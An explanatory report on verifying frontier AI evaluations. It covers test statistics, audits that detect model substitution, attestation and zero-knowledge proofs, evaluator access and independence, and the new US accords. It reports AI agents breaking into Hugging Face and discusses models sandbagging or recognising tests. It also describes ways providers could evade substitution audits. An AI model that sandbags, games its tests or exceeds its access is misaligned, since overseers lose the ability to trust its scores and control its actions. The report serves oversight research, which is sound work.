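The step scores show that the first model already does half the work, and that a moderate improvement would make it dangerous. A tester who ran only the whole attack 300 times would probably see no successes, and might conclude that the model was harmless. A model that can't do one necessary step at all is much safer. The Frontier Model Forum's example is laboratory skills, which experts may believe stop most novices from making a biological weapon. But an attacker may be able to hire someone to do the step that the model can't.

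Evaluators don't need to know in advance which step is hardest to run trials that compare people with and without the model, but small trials prove little. If 20 people use the model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The participants also have to resemble the attackers. Anthropic would have learned almost nothing from a trial with novices about what Mythos 5 could do for a well-resourced group.

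Because these results can go out of date, a tester should repeat the tests on a schedule and whenever someone publishes a much better harness. For hacking, UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months suggests testing at least twice a year. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model that fails a retest but can't recall an open-weight one, so the original margin for an open-weight model has to allow for every improvement anyone might make later.

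Each kind of evidence supports a limited claim:

| Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Failure on 300 different tasks in one harness | In this harness, the model succeeds on no more than about 1% of tasks like these |
| The same result after training on correct examples | Users who put similar effort into training it will probably fail too |
| Failure on an easier step that an attack needs | The model can't carry out attacks that depend on this step by itself |
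| A large trial in which the model gave no measurable advantage | It gives little help to people with similar skills and time |
| Lower scores than an older model with a good safety record | It probably adds little to the existing risk |

None of these would justify the rival state's declaration that its models' capabilities are within an agreed limit. The state could truthfully declare that, by a given date, none of the models it submitted had scored above the limit in a named harness after a stated amount of training. A treaty could combine that declaration with a cap on training compute, which sets an indirect ceiling on capability that no model can lower by underperforming in a test.

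## Is the tested model the one in use, and can that be proved in confidence?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. In May, a different checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at another point in its development, completed it in six of ten. A relying party that had planned its defences around the April result might have been facing a model that succeeded twice as often.

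The difference could also be chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, results at least this far apart would occur about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). A tester would need more than 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling one that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time. A relying party therefore can't depend on repeating an expensive test to find out whether a model has changed, and needs a way to check the model's identity directly.

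### Audits of models sold through an interface

Most customers use a model through an API, sending text and getting text back. The company running the service can save money by substituting a smaller model, an older release or a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely. An auditor with a genuine copy of the model can look for substitution by comparing the copy's answers with those from the API.

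In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether services were running the genuine model by asking for continuations of 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, about ten times each. Their test checks whether the service's answers differ from the genuine model's more than answers from the same source differ from each other. In simulations, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. They also audited 31 commercial offerings of Llama models, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 didn't match the weights Meta had released. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have set something up wrongly.

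Unofficial resellers look worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. Of 24 model offerings from three such services, 11 failed a check of whether they answered in the way characteristic of the advertised model. Products sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% for Google's own service. A service that passes such a check could still switch models later.

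A dishonest provider can also make substitution harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced a random 20% of answers with those of a quantized model, and the method from *Model Equality Testing* detected the substitution no better than chance. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. An auditor should therefore use fresh questions that look like ordinary requests.

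Newer audits are better at detecting partial substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers, because each model has its own biases in the numbers it picks. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It first adjusts for harmless settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

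| Audit | Substitution | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Altered model on every request | 77% (median) |
| Cai and colleagues, same method | Quantized model on 20% of requests | About 5%, no better than chance |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Another model on 30% of requests | 85% on average, for pairs of models that differ enough |
| *API-TAIL* | Another model on 10% of 200 requests | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |

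*API-TAIL* raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest services. If one service in ten substitutes models and the audit catches all of them, then at a 6.9% false-alarm rate only about 62% of the services that fail would have substituted models. The customer should therefore repeat the audit before accusing anyone.

The method also did badly in a case that resembles an unannounced version change, where a model's previous release, running on its developer's own platform with ordinary settings, supplied some of the answers. *API-TAIL* never detected the substitution when the previous release supplied 10% of the answers, and detected it 7% of the time when the share was 25%.

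All these audits need a trustworthy source of the genuine model for comparison. For a closed model, the developer is often the only source, so an audit can catch a reseller that cheats but not a developer that had one version tested and sells another.

### A confidential check in four steps

A developer that is willing to cooperate can prove more than this without handing over its weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype in which the developer keeps the weights secret from the evaluator and the evaluator keeps the questions secret from the developer. A check of this kind has four steps:

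1. The developer commits to the weights. It runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. The developer can publish this hash without revealing the weights.
2. The agreed test runs inside secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and shuts out even the machine's owner. Each side first checks a signed report of the software that the hardware has loaded. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test, both encrypted so that only the secure hardware can read them.
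3. The hardware signs the result. The signature covers the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, so nobody can later attach the score to another model. The signed statement, called an attestation, goes into a public log.
4. The relying party checks the model in use. The deployed service also runs in secure hardware, which refuses to load weights whose hash differs from the one in the log. It signs each answer, so a customer can confirm that the tested model produced it.

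| Step | What it assumes | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The hash function is sound | Nobody has to trust the developer about the hash, because the hardware recalculates it |
| Test | The hardware keeps both sides out, and its software does what they think | The developer and the evaluator trust the chipmaker with their secrets |
| Signature | Nobody has stolen or misused the chipmaker's signing key | The relying party trusts the maker of the chip that ran the test |
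| Later check | The use that matters goes through the attested service | The relying party trusts the maker of the chips in the deployed service |

In the prototype, everyone has to trust Amazon, which supplied the secure hardware. The benefits agency could probably accept that. A Chinese agency that wanted to check an American model would probably have to trust Nvidia, and it would worry that the US government could obtain Nvidia's signing key and use it to sign a false result. The US government would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Under a treaty, the state that owns the machine could also spend months attacking it in private.

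Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which signature to believe. If three makers each had an independent 5% chance of having compromised hardware, the chance that all three signatures were worthless would be about 0.01%. But one compromised maker is enough to leak the weights or the questions, and the chance of having at least one would rise from 5% with a single maker to 14% with three. States would gain confidence in the result but lose some secrecy.

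### The cost of secure hardware, and what to sign

The prototype was slow because it used ordinary processors instead of graphics chips (GPUs). It ran a quantized Llama model with 8 billion parameters at 1.84 tokens a second, for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An unprotected GPU produced 202 tokens a second, for $0.12 per 100,000. Protected GPUs run much closer to normal speed. When Cai and colleagues ran a model of similar size on an Nvidia H100 with its security features switched on, throughput fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one.

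Those tests used a single chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies scale as the main limitation and concludes that the technology needs more research before regulators or treaty parties can rely on it. However, it cites an older source for the claim that the technology doesn't support several GPUs at once, and that source also says Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation.

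A hash can be stricter than a customer needs, because quantizing a model changes its hash even if the model behaves almost identically. Schnabl and colleagues therefore have the secure hardware quantize the model and sign a statement linking the two hashes. The statement shows where the quantized model came from, but not that it is equally capable. In their tests the quantized model scored 51.4% on a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 58.9% for the unquantized one, although the two also ran with different context sizes.

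A provider can change a product without changing its weights, through hidden instructions, filters or the way the software chooses each word. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) recommends that providers commit to these settings too and sign a log of every change. Software agents need further safeguards because one agent may use several models. *KNOX* (2026) ties each model's output to a hash of its weights, so nobody can secretly replace the model that plans the work or the one that judges it.

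Microsoft already sells an Azure cloud service that runs a language model in secure hardware under a published list of approved models, software and system prompts, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The paper proposes a similar arrangement for judging public grant applications, which is close to what the benefits agency does. The agency could require the vendor to sign the same details and to announce a new hash whenever it changes the model.

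### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chipmaker. The provider commits to its weights and attaches a mathematical proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the weights. The method encodes the calculation so that one wrong step changes most of the encoding, and the checker can therefore inspect a few random places and almost certainly detect any cheating.

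On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

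Proving that a particular model produced an answer still takes far more computation than producing the answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, while *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system designed for open-weight models. Their figures use different hardware and baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model in the test | Proving cost, as a multiple of ordinary running | Hides the weights |
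|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 249–341 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41–50 | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, with 17 billion active | 72–94 | Yes |

For the benefits agency, even a 94-fold overhead might be acceptable. If each application and its answer fit within 1,024 tokens, one H100 could generate proofs for a month's 10,000 decisions in about 26 hours. The proofs would take up about 190 gigabytes, and the agency could check a few hundred of them at random. A company with millions of users would need a vast number of extra chips to prove every answer.

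The main technical difficulty is that ordinary AI calculations don't repeat exactly. Computers round each number, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling. That difference can change one word of the model's output, which can then change the words after it. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by basing their proofs on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

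The whole-number version differs slightly from the original model. Solberg found that one model's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in Anthropic's tests, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. For the proof and the test score to apply to the same model, the evaluator has to test the whole-number version and the provider has to serve it to customers.

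FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and doesn't hide the model's architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). By default, each proof covers a single token of the reply. Solberg points out that a provider could cut a reply short and the proof would still pass. His own competing system proves whole replies and handles contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs would gradually leak a closed model's weights. Both context limits are far below the million tokens that CAISI allowed for each hacking task, so neither system could yet prove a long test of an AI agent.

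These limits may not last. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove that answers came from models running in the ordinary way, including rounding and random word choice. It is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its fullest demonstration took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Mathematical proofs also require some trust in software. FlashProve uses the proof assistant Lean to verify the security of its protocol, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, according to Help Net Security. A government would need its own experts to read the code.

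### Recomputing a random sample

A verifier can also check a declared computation by repeating a small part of it. Suppose a developer divides a training run into a million segments and publishes a hash of each segment's inputs and outputs. The verifier chooses 300 at random, obtains the data for those segments and reruns them on a machine it trusts. If 1% of the segments are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is:

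1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The same 300 segments would be enough for a run of a billion segments, because the sample size needed depends only on the share that is false. Detecting a smaller share takes a larger sample, about 3,000 segments if 0.1% are false and 30,000 if 0.01% are. A small share could well matter for a treaty, since 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations is 10²⁴, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would normally allow for an entire training run.

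The developer must publish its hashes before anyone chooses the sample, and must not control the choice. A developer that could redraw the sample in private would need only about 20 tries, on average, to find one that missed every false segment. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies the same idea to single answers by proving a random selection of a model's layers. The method worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but in only one run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reveals only some paths through the network. A customer can check its proofs in about 12 milliseconds, but they include some of the model's weights.

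Rounding causes mismatches here too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random word choice switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models. If 1% of honest segments failed to match, a sample of 300 would contain about three false alarms. Verifiers therefore need a comparison that tolerates small differences. *TOPLOC* stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and made no errors in its own tests across several types of GPU.

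If a verifier tolerates any mismatch when rerunning part of the declared work, a developer has some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to pass such reruns is an open problem. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place, so the verifier still has to account for the rest of the chips' time.

### A data centre that both sides have checked

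To rerun a segment, the verifier needs the developer's weights and training data on a machine the verifier trusts, but a developer won't send those to a rival's machine. The "mutually verified" data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could host the rerun, because both sides would inspect it before sending it any secrets. They also propose narrow-purpose monitoring devices in the data centres that each state declares, which would supply evidence of what the chips there had done.

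A device that does one job is easier to inspect than a modern AI chip. Neither side would have to accept the other's word for its design, because experts could scan some of the devices and compare them with the published plans. (Baker and colleagues say that reliable ways of making this comparison still need research.)

Random selection would also help here. Suppose the two states build 200 devices and take apart 100 chosen at random. If five of the 200 contained a hidden fault, the chance of missing all five would be about 3%. A single faulty device would go undetected half the time, so the system shouldn't depend on any one device.

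| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs | Verification hardware and shared data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | On sale, though not proven against a hostile state | Research prototypes | Would take years of serious effort |
| Added cost | 3–15% of throughput in one single-chip test | About 40 to 340 times ordinary running | New devices and a new site, with no measured price |
| What the relying party trusts | The chipmaker | The mathematics and the checking software | Devices and a site that its own experts have inspected |
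| What it could cover | Tests and everyday answers | Short answers | Training and use at declared data centres |

The benefits agency should choose secure hardware if it trusts the chipmaker, and could add proofs for a few disputed decisions. The shared data centre would suit rival states best because neither has to trust the other's chips, but it hasn't been built yet. Until it is, they could exchange hashes of their declared models at almost no cost. If inspectors later gained access to a model, they could use the hash to check whether it was the one declared.

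### A genuine signature on a bad test

None of these methods shows that the test was good. Secure hardware would still sign a low score if a poor harness or deliberate underperformance had caused it. A better harness can also increase the model's practical abilities without changing its weights, so the hash would still match.

Confidentiality can make a bad test harder to spot. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues releases a single overall score, without the transcripts that could reveal cheating. An evaluator using such a system would need either permission to see at least some transcripts or a program inside the secure hardware that searched the transcripts for cheating. Both sides would have to agree on that program before the test.

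These methods also do not rule out the existence of other models. A state could validly sign every answer from a weak model while running a stronger one in an undeclared data centre. A developer could test twenty checkpoints in private and submit only the weakest. If it then deployed a different checkpoint, the hash would not match, but only people with access to the deployed model could discover that.

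## Do evaluators have enough access and independence?

To catch a developer that tested twenty checkpoints and submitted the weakest, an outsider would need to see the developer's records of all twenty. Outside evaluators rarely see such records. Many get a few days with a nearly finished model, on terms the developer sets. Before deciding how much to trust a clean report, a relying party therefore needs to know what the evaluator could see and what it was free to say.

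### What each level of access can show

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator sends prompts through the same public interface as any customer. This is enough to support a lower-bound claim about the product on sale, and the benefits agency needs little more. But safeguards can hide what a model can do. Suppose a model could complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 55 of those 60. The evaluator would record a score of 5, while an attacker who found a way around the refusals could complete up to 60.

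To measure a model's underlying ability, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 access to a "helpful-only" version without refusal training or filters, as well as to early checkpoints and the release candidates.

Transcripts and records of a model's written reasoning help an evaluator judge whether a score is genuine. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists could miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading these records.

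Evaluators who are allowed to train a model further (fine-tuning) can find abilities that prompts don't bring out, as happened with UK AISI's sandbagging models. Evaluators who have the weights can also study the model's internal activity and compute a hash to identify it. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need this deeper access because models can recognise a test and behave differently.

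An evaluator with access to internal documents and staff can learn about unpublished tests, other checkpoints, and what the company does with its models before release. This is how METR discovered that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

| Access | What it adds | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Results that a customer would get | Lower bound for the product on sale |
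| Version without safeguards | Abilities that refusals hide | Lower bound for the model itself |
| Transcripts and reasoning records | Signs of cheating or of the model recognising the test | Either bound, with more confidence that the score is genuine |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompts don't bring out | Upper bound for users who put similar effort into training |
| Weights | The model's internal activity and its identity | Upper bound tied to one particular model |
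| Internal documents and staff | Unpublished tests, other checkpoints and internal use | Part of a completeness claim about one company |

Even internal documents and staff cover only one company, so they wouldn't reveal a laboratory that a rival state hadn't declared.

The timing of evaluators' access matters as well as its depth. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like this one, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors that use.

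### From testing a model to auditing a company

An evaluation measures a model, while an audit checks whether a company's claims about its models and safeguards are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that would show how much confidence an audit deserves.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for every developer whose systems are within about a year of the state of the art. Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of company-wide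 risks. At Level 4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

A customer can often accept Level 1, because it can sue a vendor that deceived the auditors and can test the product itself. A treaty party can do neither and must assume its rival might be lying, so it needs something like Level 4, which nobody can yet provide.

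Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings expire. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if one stopped being true, for example because the developer changed the model. They warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if developers adopted the paper's recommendations. Their admission that the two highest levels don't work yet is therefore more credible than their case for more auditing.

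### When access produces little evidence

After leading companies promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which discusses how to make the results useful. An announcement that evaluators have "access" describes what they are allowed to look at, but anyone relying on their results needs to know what they actually examined and how well.

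Suppose a developer lets an evaluator see records of 50,000 internal test runs, 20 of which show a dangerous ability. If the evaluator has time to read 500 at random, the chance that it misses all 20 is:

(1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 82%

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator the records of 50,000 runs, 20 of which are dangerous. An evaluator that read only a small sample could miss all 20 and truthfully report that it had full access to the records and found nothing. It would have to read about 7,000 records, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous run. An AI system could read all 50,000, but it could still miss all 20 if it didn't recognise that kind of run as dangerous.

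Three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong.

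Tests before release are rushed too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra, NPR reported. It reduced the scope of its work and got four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

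Short tests mainly weaken upper-bound claims, since elicitation takes time. Evaluators should therefore report how many days and how much staff time they spent next to the result.

### What companies do with the findings

An evaluator with good access can find a serious problem and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers respond to outside findings. It identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. It classified 211 of these findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own policies. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

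The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a model change or a new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure overstates how many findings developers ignored, by an unknown amount, because a company that quietly fixed a problem counts as not having responded. If developers quietly fixed half of the 154 findings without a response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%, but an outsider couldn't tell which of the 154 were fixed. A buyer that reads about a weakness in a model should therefore ask the vendor what it changed, then repeat the test.

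The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend similar formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up. (One of them, Stephen Casper, also contributed to the auditing paper, so the agreement between the two isn't independent support.)

### Who pays the evaluator, and who chooses it

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to keep that developer happy. According to NPR, METR said in one report that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it also disclosed that free use of the companies' products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Evaluators need access to new models to do their work, so refusing fees removes only some of their dependence on developers.

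Personal ties can also compromise evaluators' independence. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and some people involved in the project had close relationships with company employees. NPR reported that the field consists of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks experts' careers have probably crossed with those of the people they assess. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor. In such a small field, a long cooling-off period would improve independence but could leave too few competent auditors.

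The developer usually chooses its evaluator, and can stop using one whose findings it dislikes. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. With one evaluator, the chance of a clean report is 30%. If the developer could privately hire five evaluators and publish one clean report, the chance that it gets one is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If a developer commissions five evaluations and publishes only the most favourable, the result can mislead even when every evaluator is honest. Requiring developers to disclose every engagement would largely solve this, because readers would see that four other reports were missing. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that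 make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

One such arrangement would be a common fund that a public body used to hire and assign evaluators. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord paid $10 million a year, the fund would have six times CAISI's budget. Developers would still pay, but none could save money or get a more favorable report by complaining about its evaluator.

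An evaluator's independence depends as much on its right to publish as on its funding. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI let evaluators publish without its approval if they had independently tested the released model. Evaluators that tested a model before release had signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's prior approval to publish, with possible redactions. The relying party therefore gets the least filtered findings only after customers and attackers already have the model.

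### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. If the companies keep these promises, evaluators could examine early model checkpoints, internal test results and daily practice, and follow up on what they find.

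Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. NPR reported that another part of Anthropic already had a business relationship with Accenture to promote the use of its AI tools, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. The partnership could still produce useful findings, but a reader would want to know whether Accenture could lose money if its assessors criticise Anthropic. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight at all.

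OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to Mother Jones, the terms differ considerably:

| Assessor | Announced access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | "Agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" | OpenAI acknowledges a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Four months inside OpenAI | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff Apollo may interview |
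| Transluce | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Nobody has said what this includes |

METR had written in October that independent evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. None of the announced terms clearly provides this. An assessor that speaks only to staff OpenAI has selected can confirm much of what the company claims, but has no good way to learn about a problem known only to a team it never meets. These agreements therefore support claims about what the assessors saw, but offer little support for a claim that they saw everything relevant.

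Goodfire would be checking its own work if it assessed safeguards it had helped to build. Its technology helps developers see what is happening inside a model, and its announced work includes monitoring training, fixing unwanted behaviour and improving alignment.

Mother Jones is a harsh critic, and its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, while praising the choice of assessors. He welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but says they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He hopes this first phase will lead to something stronger.

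Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how such a programme could fail: evaluators could have too little access or too few resources, or their findings could carry little weight in the company's decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, with public reports. This would help a relying party, because a report that three of five claims held up under testing is easier to use than a general statement that the company takes safety seriously. Apollo is now one of OpenAI's assessors, so readers can eventually compare its agreement with OpenAI to these principles.

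### Developers' reasons for limiting access

OpenAI reserved the right to withhold information from Apollo for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Each can be a good reason. Someone who steals a leading model's weights gets most of what the developer spent years building, and each person given access adds to the risk of a leak. An evaluator that works with several developers could also reveal one company's methods to another, even by accident.

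In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence "in appropriate contexts", as a complement to the developer's own tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) went further and called independent evaluations critical to the safety ecosystem. Neither position settles who decides what access is appropriate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't specify what this means.

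Companies in other industries already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers, and pay security testers to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although the errors that Greenblatt described make this a poor substitute for reading it. The auditors would give the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a redacted version.

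These methods address much of the security objection but not all of it, so a developer will sometimes be right to refuse access. The evaluator's public report could then list each refusal and the reason for it, so that readers would know what the evaluator couldn't check. A company with a few good reasons for secrecy would lose little from such a list.

### The White House Accord's external auditors

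Under the White House Accord of September 2026, each company would monitor its own models, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories don't support turning these commitments into law immediately, but say that doing so may make sense "over time".

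On 3 December the administration and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committee to meet by then. The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards exist. They could use that month to learn how the company works, but if they help write the standards, they will later be checking compliance with their own advice.

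Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that the Accord has no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could comply even if one hired a rigorous evaluator and the other a friendly one with a narrow brief. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the Accord's own terms support her objection. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has already said its four November agreements fulfil its commitments under the Accord.

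The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies under audit will help decide what a good audit is. These companies have technical knowledge that an outside body would lack. But Brundage and colleagues would have a nonprofit set the standards, modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. The government would approve the standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

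Donald Trump has called the Accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). His administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies comply, according to the Associated Press. Before the Accord, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits. The new deadlines could give every signatory an auditor by January, but they don't guarantee that the audits will be independent.

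### A secret threshold for hacking

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability within 60 days. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

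Thirty days contains roughly 20 business days, which evaluators' own standard describes as often necessary, so the government could do a serious test if it received the full period. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump delayed signing that draft after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. The government can also apply pressure in other ways. The same report says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer might therefore cooperate to avoid worse treatment, or decline because it fears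 what the government will do with a high score.

Officials have a serious reason to keep benchmarks secret. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a published benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of training data. But Hickok objects that the secrecy covers too much. Congress is not guaranteed even an unclassified summary, and researchers can't learn what the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently.

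The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA both setting the threshold and deciding which models meet it. If the threshold is badly chosen, nobody outside the NSA has the authority and expertise to find the mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, so those centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

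A coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump in September to publish the framework for these reviews. The government could publish who makes each decision, how developers can challenge it, how long testers had, and how many models they reviewed, without revealing the questions or describing any attacks.

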